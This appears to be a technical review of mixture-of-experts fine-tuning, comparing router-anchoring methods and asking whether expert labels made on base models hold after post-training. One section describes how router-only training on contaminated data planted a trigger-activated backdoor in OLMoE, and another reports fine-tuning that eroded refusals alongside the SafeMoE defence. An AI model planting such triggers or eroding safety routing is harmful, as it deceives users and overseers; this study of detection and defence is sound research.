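Descriptions of experts are most likely to stay accurate after fine-tuning if tokens keep going to the same experts, and ESFT also relies on this consistency. A team has five options, listed roughly from loosest to strictest: let the router train freely, re-apply the load-balancing loss, pull the router gently towards the base model's routing (soft anchoring), freeze the router, or force tokens through experts that the base model favours. The load-balancing loss, however, encourages equal loads across experts rather than the base model's routing.

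Lee and colleagues tested all of these except freezing. Besides their maths runs on Moonlight, they fine-tuned its base model separately on 20,000 coding questions. They tested the models on nine benchmarks, three each for maths, coding, and general knowledge and reasoning. The in-domain score is a model's average on the three benchmarks that match the subject of its training data.

### No constraint

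After plain SFT on maths, Moonlight averaged 29.4 on the three maths benchmarks and 15.7 on the other six. The maths result is weak, because the base model already averaged 26.9 on the same three benchmarks. Its score on one of them, MATH-500, fell from 26.2 to 19.5 after SFT.

The score on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test that Lee and colleagues left out of the nine, fell from 26.4 to 13.7. Random guessing would give 25, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required format. Some of the differences between training methods may therefore reflect answer formatting more than knowledge or skill. All the Moonlight runs used the same learning rate and number of epochs, and plain SFT might have done better with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs.

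### Re-applying the load-balancing loss

A load-balancing loss can move routing away from the base model even when it balances the load as intended. For example, four experts might receive 45%, 35%, 15% and 5% of the assignments in the base model. Perfect balance would give each 25%, which is a total variation distance of 0.30 from the base loads. In Moonlight, adding the loss lowered the top-k overlap with the base model from 0.469 to 0.420 on maths and from 0.482 to 0.391 on coding.

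The loss had a less consistent effect on performance. Moonlight scored 31.9 on in-domain maths with the loss, slightly above its 29.4 with plain SFT. When Lee and colleagues trained on OpenR1-Math, a separate collection of about 94,000 maths examples, the average over all nine benchmarks was 31.2 with the loss and 40.4 without it.

Older results are also mixed. Muennighoff and colleagues got better scores for OLMoE without the loss, while Zhu and colleagues got better scores for LLaMA-MoE with it. *ST-MoE* (2022) reports a small benefit on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. In that model, each expert could process only a fixed number of tokens, and the layer skipped any beyond that limit. The loss raised the score by 0.8 to 0.9 points at the two tightest limits and made no real difference at the two loosest. At the tightest limit, it also reduced the share of skipped tokens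 from 15.6% to 10.6%. The benefit may therefore have come from fitting more tokens into the experts, which would not carry over to a model without such limits. However, *ST-MoE* also reports that skipping 10–15% of tokens generally did little harm.

### Soft anchoring with Router Prior Bias

Router Prior Bias (RPB), the method that gives the paper by Lee and colleagues its name, changes the router's logits during training to favour experts that the base model used on the same example. It works as follows:

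1. Run every training example through the frozen base model. In each layer, average the router's softmax probabilities over the question and, separately, over the answer. These averages are the prior.
2. Limit each average to between a twentieth of an equal share and five times an equal share, so that no expert gets an extreme bias.
3. Take the logarithms and subtract their mean across experts.
4. During fine-tuning, add the result to the current router's logits before top-k selection.
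5. Remove the bias when testing the model.

If π_e is the prior for expert e, c_e is its value after step 2, and E is the number of experts, the bias and the new logit are

$$b_e=\ln c_e-\frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E}\ln c_j,\qquad z'_e=z_e+\beta\,b_e$$

The strength β is 1 in the main experiments, and β = 0 gives plain SFT. The router's weights remain trainable, and each token still influences its own selection through z_e. One pass through the data produces the prior, which is a table of about 67 million numbers for Moonlight's 20,000 maths examples.

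The prior is an average over a whole question or answer, so it does not reproduce the base model's choice for each token. Suppose the toy layer with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 processes a token in an answer whose average probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. With β = 1, the bias changes the logits to 2.30, 0.90, 1.09 and −1.79. The layer now selects the third expert instead of the second, even though its router is still the same as the base model's.

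### Three other anchors

Lee and colleagues also tried three anchors that add a penalty to the training loss instead of changing the logits directly. Router-L2 penalizes changes in the router's weight matrix W, averaged over layers:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_{\ell}\lVert W_\ell-W_\ell^{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

It needs no prior, and with a large enough λ it would amount to freezing the router. KL-to-base penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and the router's current probabilities for each token. Logit-L2 subtracts the mean across experts from both the router's current logits and the logarithms of the prior, then penalizes the squared difference between them. Both use the same question and answer averages as RPB, so they too pull tokens towards an average instead of towards their own earlier experts.

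The table shows average scores over all nine benchmarks, each from three training runs.

| Method | Moonlight, maths | Moonlight, coding | Moonlight, OpenR1-Math | Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths | Qwen3-30B-A3B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 20.3 | 33.3 | 40.4 | 57.0 | 64.1 |
| Load-balancing loss | 20.6 | 34.0 | 31.2 | 54.9 | 63.0 |
| RPB | 28.3 | 39.6 | 41.4 | 57.6 | 63.1 |
| Router-L2 | 27.7 | 39.4 | not tested | 57.4 | 63.9 |
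| KL-to-base | 27.5 | 39.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Logit-L2 | 27.2 | 39.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On the two 20,000-example datasets, all four anchors improved Moonlight by about six to eight points over plain SFT. With RPB, Moonlight scored 45.8 on in-domain maths and averaged 19.5 on the other six benchmarks. Since the four anchors did about equally well, Lee and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from holding the router near the base model while letting it train, regardless of the particular form of the anchor.

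Using the base model as a reference seems to matter. Lee and colleagues also tried the z-loss from ST-MoE, which discourages large router logits but ignores the base model. After maths training with the z-loss, Moonlight averaged 16.3 over a wider set of twelve benchmarks, compared with 18.5 for plain SFT and 25.1 for RPB. The z-loss result comes from a single run in a separate batch of experiments.

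### Where the advantage disappears

On the Qwen3-30B-A3B base model, RPB led plain SFT by 0.6 points after maths training, which is less than the variation between runs. After coding training, plain SFT had the highest score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this reversal and say they can't predict which models will benefit from anchoring.

The gain also depended on the data. On OpenR1-Math, RPB improved Moonlight by only one point over plain SFT, but plain SFT had already done twice as well there as on the smaller maths set. At least for Moonlight, anchoring helped most where plain SFT did badly. Anchoring may work partly by protecting against a poor training run. If so, a team that tunes plain SFT carefully would gain less from it.

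A difference in set-up may also have contributed. Lee and colleagues switched off the rule that updates Moonlight's selection bias when they trained with RPB, but they don't say whether they did the same for plain SFT. At the step size of 0.001 from the first section, the rule could move an expert's bias by up to 0.78 over the 782 training steps, a large change for scores that lie between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has no selection bias, and in a single run on maths, RPB raised its average by only 1.9 points over plain SFT, from 14.2 to 16.1. However, the OpenR1-Math result is evidence against this explanation, because the same difference in set-up should have hurt plain SFT there too.

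### Freezing the router

In 2022, researchers froze routers mainly to prevent overfitting. In *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) found that their models overfitted small fine-tuning datasets, which often made routing inconsistent, so they froze the router and experts and trained the rest of the model. Their 12-layer multilingual model had one block of 32 experts and sent each token to a single expert.

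Freezing the router and experts together raised accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 71.7 to 72.2 with the paper's own router design and from 71.2 to 71.6 with an ordinary router. The experiment can't separate the effect of freezing the router from that of freezing the experts.

Chi and colleagues kept the load-balancing loss on while the router was frozen and report that this helped. The loss can still work in that case because it changes the hidden states. They also show that the ordinary prediction loss pushes hidden states along the router's rows. Part of its gradient passes through the routing weight of the selected expert and reaches the hidden state h as

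$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\,w_j$$

Here w_j is the router's row for expert j, and each c_j depends on the routing probabilities and on how the selected expert's output affects the loss. Chi and colleagues derived this term to explain why hidden states cluster around the router's rows during pretraining. But the term remains when the rows are frozen, and it moves the hidden states in directions that can change which experts the router selects.

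*ST-MoE* describes a related experiment on a model with 32 experts in every fourth feed-forward layer. Training everything except the MoE layers worked about as well as training the whole model. Training only the MoE layers, which hold about 80% of the parameters, did much worse. The ST-MoE team suspects that this was because so few layers had experts, so the result is weak evidence about models such as OLMoE that have them in every layer. The experiment also did not separate the effect of training the router from that of training the experts.

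Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, tested when to freeze the router. They fine-tuned OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE on LIMA, a small set of curated instructions. In each half of training they froze the router, the experts or nothing, which gives nine combinations. They recommend training everything in the first half and freezing the router in the second, which would let the router adapt to the new data before its weights are fixed.

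The evidence for that schedule is weak. The nine combinations differed by less than one percentage point in average accuracy for each model, and Qiu and colleagues describe full fine-tuning and router freezing as comparable. Freezing the experts in the second half was consistently worse, and choices made in the first half mattered more, which they suggest may be due to the learning-rate schedule. A short run on a small dataset may change routing too little to show much benefit from freezing the router.

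When Yao and colleagues froze only the router in longer task-specific runs, OLMoE lost 2.6 points and Qwen1.5-MoE gained 0.8. The effect of freezing therefore seems modest, but it depends on the model.

Software for post-training also makes freezing easy, though not always automatic:

- Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, does not train the router by default when it fine-tunes Qwen3's MoE models, according to Qwen's documentation.
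- Megatron Bridge converts models for large-scale training. NVIDIA's *Adapting Megatron Bridge in Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* advises users to consider freezing the router and turning off load balancing if training is unstable.
- NeMo RL is NVIDIA's reinforcement-learning library. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.models.policy* lists router freezing as a required true-or-false setting and gives no default.
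- ChatLearn is another reinforcement-learning framework. The ChatLearn documentation recommends weakening or removing the balancing loss and slowing the selection-bias updates in models such as Moonlight.

Routing replay is a separate option, and both NVIDIA's *Router Replay* and Swift's *Router Replay (R2/R3)* list it as off by default.

NVIDIA's advice includes setting the update rate of the selection bias to zero. Otherwise, a team that freezes only the router's weight matrix may still change routing through the bias.

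### Forcing the base model's routes

The strictest version that Lee and colleagues tested selects experts using only the same prior as RPB, without the router's logits. For each question or answer, every token goes to the six experts with the highest average probability in the base model. The router still sets the weights on their outputs. After training, they removed the constraint and tested the model with its ordinary router.

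They also shuffled the prior to test whether it has to favour the right experts. One shuffle exchanged experts only within the same co-activation community, which changed 46% of the prior's top six experts on maths and 60% on coding. The other exchanged experts across all communities and changed about 90%. The table shows the nine-benchmark average for Moonlight and the community NMI with the base model.

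| Routing during training | Maths score | Maths NMI | Coding score | Coding NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 20.3 | 0.575 | 33.3 | 0.588 |
| RPB | 28.3 | 0.631 | 39.6 | 0.629 |
| RPB, shuffled within communities | 27.2 | 0.632 | 39.0 | 0.632 |
| Forced | 24.1 | 0.634 | 31.5 | 0.642 |
| Forced, shuffled within communities | 18.8 | 0.634 | 24.9 | 0.636 |
| Forced, shuffled across communities | 3.6 | 0.642 | 18.0 | 0.650 |

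Lee and colleagues conclude that the retained communities are a by-product of soft anchoring and not the cause of its benefit, so training a model to maximize NMI would be a mistake. Forced routing preserved the base model's communities as well as RPB or better, as measured by NMI, but scored about four points lower on maths and eight points lower on coding. The forced version with experts shuffled across communities had the highest NMI and by far the lowest scores.

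NMI looks even less useful as a target when real graphs are compared with random ones that keep only each expert's activity level. On maths, the real graph's NMI exceeded the random graph's by 0.050 for RPB, 0.039 for forced routing and 0.053 for plain SFT. RPB no longer leads plain SFT on this measure, so its apparent lead probably reflects how active each expert is more than which experts work together.

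The experiment is weaker evidence that strictly following the base model's routing is harmful. Forced routing gave every token in an answer the same six experts, whereas the base model would have chosen different ones for a number and a comma. The model was also trained without token-by-token expert selection but tested with it. Either problem could explain the lower scores, and the forced version still beat plain SFT on maths by about four points. A fairer test would record the experts that the base model selects for each token and use those throughout fine-tuning.

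### What this means for stable experts

Soft anchoring does little to keep expert descriptions accurate after fine-tuning. On maths, RPB raised the top-k overlap from 0.469 to 0.485, so each token kept about 2.9 of its six original experts instead of 2.8. On coding, the overlap was 0.481 with RPB and 0.482 with plain SFT. The anchored model answered many more questions correctly, but about half of its expert selections still changed.

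The prior seems to have had little effect on which experts individual tokens were routed to. When Lee and colleagues shuffled experts within communities, the trained model's overlap with the base model was nearly the same as with the correct prior. A good benchmark score after anchoring is therefore no evidence that individual experts have kept their roles.

Router-L2 hints at what freezing the router would do. It penalizes changes in the router's weights directly, yet its overlap on maths was only 0.480 in the one run that Lee and colleagues measured. They don't report how far the weights moved. If the penalty kept the weights nearly unchanged, most of the drift must have come from changes in the hidden states, and freezing the router would not have prevented it. This would be consistent with what Wang, Gu and colleagues found in merged models, where changed inputs accounted for most of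 the routing change within a layer.

A more direct approach would be to penalize each token's departure from its own base-model routing. This would require running a frozen copy of the base model on the same training text, and the penalty would have to influence the attention and expert weights that produce the hidden states. RA-MoE already uses a routing penalty in this way, but with English routing as the target. Lee and colleagues did not test a token-by-token penalty, so how much it would reduce performance is unknown.

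A team could also guarantee full overlap by running the base model alongside the fine-tuned one, even after release, and using the base model's expert selections for every token. Every request would then require the compute to run a second model. The experts' weights could still change unless the team also froze them, as Chi and colleagues did.

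## Whether descriptions of experts made on the base model still hold

Even if every token kept its original experts, descriptions of those experts could still become wrong. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe one expert in OLMoE's last layer as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematics papers. A reader could take three claims from this description:

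- The selection claim is that the router picks this expert for tokens inside LaTeX formatting commands.
- The computation claim is that the expert's output makes a closing bracket more likely.
- The effect claim is that the model would close LaTeX brackets less reliably without this expert.

Post-training can break one of these claims and leave the others intact.

### How each claim can fail

For an expert e and a hidden state h, the selection claim concerns when the routing weight g_e(h) is above zero, and the computation claim concerns the expert's output E_e(h). The effect claim concerns the whole model. Researchers test it by ablation, which means removing the expert and measuring the damage:

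$$\Delta_e=\mathcal{L}_{\text{without }e}-\mathcal{L}$$

Here L is the model's prediction error on a fixed text.

Routing drift invalidates claims about which tokens are routed to an expert, and expert drift invalidates claims about what the expert computes. Claims about the expert's effect on the model's output may no longer hold after either kind of drift, or after changes elsewhere in the model.

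| What training changes | Selection | Computation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sends LaTeX tokens to other experts | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| The expert's weights change, and it now promotes other tokens | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The expert's output doubles and its routing weight halves | Holds | Holds in direction, fails in size | Holds |
| Another layer learns to predict the same brackets | Holds | Holds | Shrinks |
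| The expert's routing weight grows | Holds | Holds | Usually grows |

In the fourth case, the expert receives the same tokens and gives the same output, but removing it has a different effect. Suppose that without the expert, the model gives a closing bracket and one other token a probability of 0.50 each. The expert raises the bracket's logit by 2 relative to the other token's, which brings the bracket's probability to 0.88. If another layer then learns to add 2 as well, the probability is 0.98 with the expert and 0.88 without it. Removing the expert now lowers the probability by 0.10 instead of 0.38.

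An expert with unchanged weights can also give a different output for the same word, because changes in earlier layers alter the hidden state it receives. A description of what that expert computes for particular words in the base model may therefore no longer hold after fine-tuning.

Several results on adaptation fit this scheme. The language labels that vanished in Nemotron after further training were claims about when experts are selected. Xie and colleagues froze the experts and retrained the router to look for failures of computation.

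### How researchers make labels, and on which checkpoints

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, an open model from Baidu. They ran two million tokens of mixed text through each model in passages of 32 tokens. They then ranked the passages for each expert by its largest single contribution to the hidden state:

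$$\text{score}(s,e)=\max_{t\in s}\;g_e(h_t)\,\lVert E_e(h_t)\rVert$$

In this formula, s is a passage and h_t is the hidden state of token t. A language model read 20 of the 40 highest-scoring passages and the tokens that the expert promoted most, then wrote a one-sentence label. The same model then used the label to distinguish ten more of the expert's top passages from ten that had activated other experts. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines precision (the share of picked passages that were correct) with recall (the share of correct passages that were picked), and a perfect score is 1.

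Such a label describes an expert at its most active. If tokens were spread evenly across experts, an OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of the two million tokens, but its label is based on 20 passages and tested on ten more.

To test whether the labelled experts influence the output, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the expert's label. Every prompt had a trigger word, where the label predicted that the expert would run, and a target word that the expert should promote. For example, in "the elephant in the room", the second "the" might be the trigger and "room" the target. They then estimated how much each expert in the layer contributed directly to the target's logit.

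The test's most useful result is that the labels predicted which experts the router selected on matching prompts. On most of these prompts, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. But only eight experts run for each token, so ranking in the top eight shows little beyond the fact that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router passed over the labelled expert about 80% of the time. This is unremarkable, because it would pass over any given expert 87.5% of the time if loads were even. The test also traces only the direct path from an expert to the output and ignores what later layers do with the expert's contribution. Herbst and colleagues advise treating labels as tentative and checking them with ablations.

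Their labels come from a mixture of checkpoints. The OLMoE in their list is apparently the base model, since its name lacks the "Instruct" suffix, but "Qwen3-30B-A3B" is the post-trained model, whose base version has a name ending in "Base". They did not label experts at one stage of a model's training and score those labels at another. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) develops a different way of labelling experts in OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20B, and leaves changes across training checkpoints to future work. The evidence on whether labels still hold after post-training is therefore indirect.

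### An existing route gains an effect

In one experiment on OLMoE, the experts' effect on the output changed, while their selection and computation stayed largely the same. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, reports fine-tuning only the router parameters on contaminated data, with all the experts frozen. The model learned to produce a target behaviour when its input contained a trigger, without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

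In each layer, the researchers identified the expert that the router most favoured on inputs with the trigger. Masking these 16 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts cut the rate of the target behaviour on triggered inputs from about 0.998 to about 0.23 across eight training runs. Masking comparable experts as a control had little effect. The researchers then masked one layer at a time and, in a separate test, intervened on the outputs of individual experts. In both tests, most of the effect came from the same expert in layer 2.

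In a model that had not trained on the contaminated data, the router already favoured the same expert on inputs with the trigger, but the expert's output did not drive the behaviour. Router training caused this existing route to produce the behaviour.

Router training could change an expert's effect on the model in at least two ways, even if the expert itself stays the same. It can raise the weight on the expert's output. In OLMoE, if the router had already selected an expert and its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the expert's contribution becomes four times as large. Router training can also change which experts run in later layers, so that the same contribution from layer 2 has different consequences.

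Comparing only the experts' weights and the selected experts in layer 2 would have revealed little wrong with the old description, but the ablation exposed the change. The remaining 0.23 suggests that other experts can also carry some of the behaviour, so even a large ablation effect does not show that one expert is solely responsible.

The experiment used deliberately contaminated data and one small model, so it shows that such a change is possible but not that ordinary post-training often causes it. Training aimed at the router is fairly common. *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning the routers of OLMoE, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen3-MoE to raise their benchmark scores, and notes that routers can make up as little as 0.03% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. After training that changes only these parameters, computation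 claims still hold for experts that receive the same inputs, but effect claims may not.

### Harmful requests take different routes after fine-tuning

Work on safety bears on the selection claim. Earlier studies found that some experts matter disproportionately when a model refuses harmful requests. In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) asked whether such requests still go to the same experts after fine-tuning. They started from released models that had already learned to refuse, so their results concern whether descriptions of a post-trained model still hold after further fine-tuning.

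For a harmful request x, they compared the router's probabilities at the last token before and after fine-tuning:

$$d(x)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{aligned}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)\big)$$

Each p is the softmax distribution over all experts in a layer. This measure can rise even if the selected experts stay the same, because it also depends on their probabilities.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on either 5,500 ordinary instructions or a mix of 5,000 dialogue summarization examples and 500 harmful examples. Routing drifted in both cases, and drifted further when the data included harmful examples. The share of responses that a safety classifier judged unsafe also rose, even after training on ordinary instructions.

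Drift and unsafe responses were strongly correlated in all three models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both grew during training. Almost anything that changes steadily during fine-tuning would correlate with unsafe responses in the same way.

Their remedy, SafeMoE, provides a better test. It stores the original model's routing for 100 harmful requests and adds training steps that penalize divergence from that routing, by default once per pass through the training data. A temperature setting lets the penalty concentrate on the highest-ranked experts. The table gives the percentage of responses judged unsafe. The first three models were trained on the mixture of summaries and harmful examples, and the other five on 500 harmful examples alone.

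| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

SafeMoE added about 2% to OLMoE's training time and scored slightly lower on summarization than ordinary fine-tuning (48.9 compared with 49.3). OLMoE's routing drifted most in the upper layers, and applying SafeMoE's penalty only to the upper half of the layers worked about as well as applying it to all of them.

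Most of these runs used LoRA. When Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's parameters, unsafe responses rose to 58% without the penalty and stayed at 2% with it. They take this to confirm that routing is central to safety, since the experts' weights could change in both runs.

SafeMoE's routing penalty clearly works, but it may not work by sending requests to the right experts. The penalty also shapes the hidden states that reach the router, as it does in RA-MoE, so SafeMoE could be preserving the model's whole internal representation of a harmful request, with stable routing as one result. Imposing the original routing on a model after ordinary fine-tuning, without retraining it, would test this directly. If refusals returned, that would show that the routes themselves matter.

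*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's safety behaviour can change with little change in its routing, which mostly follows the topic of a request. In that case, a description of which experts the model selects would still hold while a description of their role in refusals failed, and comparing routing would not reveal the failure.

### Experts that keep their role

Some descriptions still hold after post-training. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) identified a few experts in early layers, which they call "super experts", whose outputs contain extremely large numbers. These numbers pass into the hidden state and persist through nearly all later layers.

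Super experts are identified by recording the largest number in each expert's output over a sample of text. A super expert's value must exceed both the 99.5th percentile of all experts and a tenth of the highest value in the model, and the expert must be in a layer where the extreme hidden-state values build up. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts reached 744, 540 and 430. The next highest value was 63.5, below the cutoff of 74.4.

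Su and colleagues compared three post-trained models with their base versions and found the same super experts in both versions of each model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, layers 1, 2 and 3 each contain one (numbers 68, 92 and 82, in that order). DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two super experts and Mixtral-8x7B has one. The super experts were also the same across web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code.

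These experts matter a great deal. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks, with the random removals averaged over five runs.

| Model | Super experts removed | Full model | Without super experts | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |

Removing the three experts cut Qwen3's score on GSM8K from 89.6 to 42.4. When Su and colleagues removed ten of the more than 15,000 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, its average score on five harder benchmarks fell from 75.6 to 1.8.

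The match between base and post-trained models supports the claim that these particular experts produce the extreme outputs. The evidence about their effect on benchmark performance is less complete, because the benchmark table covers the post-trained Qwen3 and the base Mixtral and so does not compare the damage before and after post-training in the same model.

Super experts, which made up less than 0.5% of the experts in every model tested, are also a poor guide to how post-training affects the rest. Su and colleagues trace their importance to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the text is about. Removing the super experts disrupts attention throughout the model. Post-training that weakened them would hurt performance on all tasks, so training should keep them in place. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an expert that helps with LaTeX brackets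 or legal citations.

### Features that survive in dense models

Researchers have compared base and chat versions more directly in dense models, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active for each token. Many features represent something recognizable, such as Python code. Like an expert label made on a base model, an SAE trained on a base model may or may not still describe the chat version.

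Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with two to nine billion parameters. Each SAE had 65,536 features and used 100 per token. The researchers measured the share of variation in the hidden states that the SAEs failed to explain. Switching the text from web pages to chats raised the unexplained share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than those transferred from the base models.

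The loss from transfer was especially small for Qwen2.5. Galichin and colleagues suggest that its base models had already trained on a lot of conversation. If so, how well a description transfers depends partly on the pretraining data, and base models from different families may differ in how much conversation they were trained on.

Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens whose hidden states differed substantially between the base and chat models, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The SAE still captured much of the change, but with different features. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, they would share roughly 18 to 67. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and creates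 few new ones.

They use refusal to show the practical consequences. For Gemma-2-2B, they listed the 64 features whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features appeared on both lists. Features from the chat model's list could control whether it refused, but those from the base model's list worked much less well. The base model's dictionary was still useful, but its list of refusal features would have been mostly wrong for the chat model.

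If experts behave like SAE features, descriptions of what an expert computes should survive post-training better than descriptions of which tokens the router sends to it. But the analogy is loose, because an SAE's features are fixed directions that researchers apply to both models, whereas post-training can change an expert's weights. The study also has no baseline for how much small perturbations change which features are active, like the one quantization provides for routing, so some of the turnover could come from features near their activation cutoff.

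### Whether experts are clean units of meaning

A sceptic could object that most expert labels were never accurate enough for it to matter whether they still hold after further training. Lasy and colleagues make the strongest case for this, arguing that an expert usually handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics, such as C++ preprocessor commands together with herbs and spices.

To test this, they trained SAEs on OLMoE and used existing ones for GPT-OSS-20B. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if it had a single coherent topic, and into about 16.6 groups if features were assigned at random. The average expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE's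 last layer and 11.3 in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B.

These numbers are closer to random than to a single topic, but the single-group standard is strict, since a broad subject such as medicine or programming could easily span several of the 50 groups and still be a sensible label. The method also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which may have removed themes that several experts share. The result is therefore stronger evidence against each expert having one narrow topic than against experts leaning toward broad subjects.

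Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why unrelated topics might end up in the same expert. First, topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share parameters. Second, if a training batch contains few topics, a load-balancing loss has to spread each topic over many experts. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contain about four million tokens and therefore many documents.

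Lasy and colleagues also retested earlier kinds of label under harder conditions. Herbst and colleagues had used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, and had taken all the positives from each expert's strongest activations. A scorer that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 0.67 on that test. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages per expert, which lowers that baseline to 0.26, and required the context to match the label.

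| Method of labelling | OLMoE | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Label from the strongest contributions (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Label from SAE features (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.49 |

For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels made from the strongest contributions were too narrow and scored zero. Herbst and colleagues had noticed similar failures in their own test. One label was "Predicts achievement and overcoming verbs", because words such as "defeat" and "prevail" stood out in the examples. The expert also responded to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", so the label was wrong even for the checkpoint it was made from. Using that label, the scorer picked no incorrect passages but found only a tenth of the correct ones.

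The two groups may partly be measuring different things. A label can fit the few passages where an expert contributes most but not the many tokens it processes with less effect. Such a label is more useful for understanding what the expert computes, but testing a claim about which tokens are routed to it requires a label that fits those many other tokens too.

Some evidence also suggests that single neurons match single concepts more closely in experts than in dense models. Herbst and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as nouns, comments in code and fractions in LaTeX. A single neuron in the best expert usually detected a concept better than a single neuron in a comparable dense model. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports a similar advantage, but in toy networks with synthetic data. Neither result shows that a whole expert is coherent,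 because an expert can contain many neurons that each match a different, unrelated concept.

Zhou and colleagues found partial specialization in their instruction-tuned OLMoE. They looked for experts with a disproportionate share of the neurons that were important to only one domain. About 17% of experts qualified for a given domain, and they held 72% of that domain's exclusive neurons. The share of tokens routed to these experts was also 13.5 percentage points higher for that domain than for other domains. But these experts also contained neurons for other domains, so "mostly medicine, among other things" may be as precise as many labels can accurately be. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) similarly cites earlier findings that routing aligns only weakly with human subject categories.

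The objection lowers confidence in labels, but it does not mean that post-training can disrupt less. If an expert handles 11 separate topics, training can move any of them to another expert without moving the rest. A test on the expert's most obvious topic could then succeed even though several others had moved. A vague label, such as "handles code, among other things", could remain accurate after almost any change.

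A more useful test is how much accuracy a label loses between the base model and the released one. A label whose F1 goes from 0.60 to 0.58 has carried over, though it is still as flawed as it was on the base model, while one that falls from 0.60 to 0.35 has not. Both Lasy and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues already have the scoring methods for this comparison, which requires no new labels.

### Checks before reusing a description

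Making new automatic labels on the released model will often be easier than checking whether the old ones still hold. Checking is worthwhile when a description rests on evidence that took a lot of work to gather, such as detailed human analysis, or when someone wants to know whether research on base models applies to the models people use.

If further training leaves an expert's weights unchanged, the expert still computes the same function. If the router and everything before it are unchanged, the same text still selects the same experts in that layer. A claim about how an expert affects the model's output is guaranteed to hold only if the rest of the model is also unchanged.

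**Same-token overlap** tests the selection claim. Let A be the set of tokens that the base model sends to an expert and B the set that the released model sends to it, on identical text. Two ratios are needed:

$$\text{kept}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad \text{familiar}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}$$

An expert might receive 1,000 tokens before training and 3,000 afterwards, with 900 tokens in common. It has kept 90% of its old tokens, but they now make up only 30% of what it receives. If it was described as specializing in family words, it may still receive those words but no longer specialize in them. The top-k overlap for a whole model averages over such cases, so an individual expert's routing can change much more or less than the average suggests.

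The share of its base-model tokens that an expert keeps should be compared with the share expected by chance, which is the expert's load in the released model. An expert that now receives 40% of all tokens would keep about 40% of its old ones by chance. Comparing the base model with its own 8-bit version gives a noise floor for routing changes. The comparison should also be repeated on only the tokens that the expert's label mentions, because the expert may have lost those while keeping its others.

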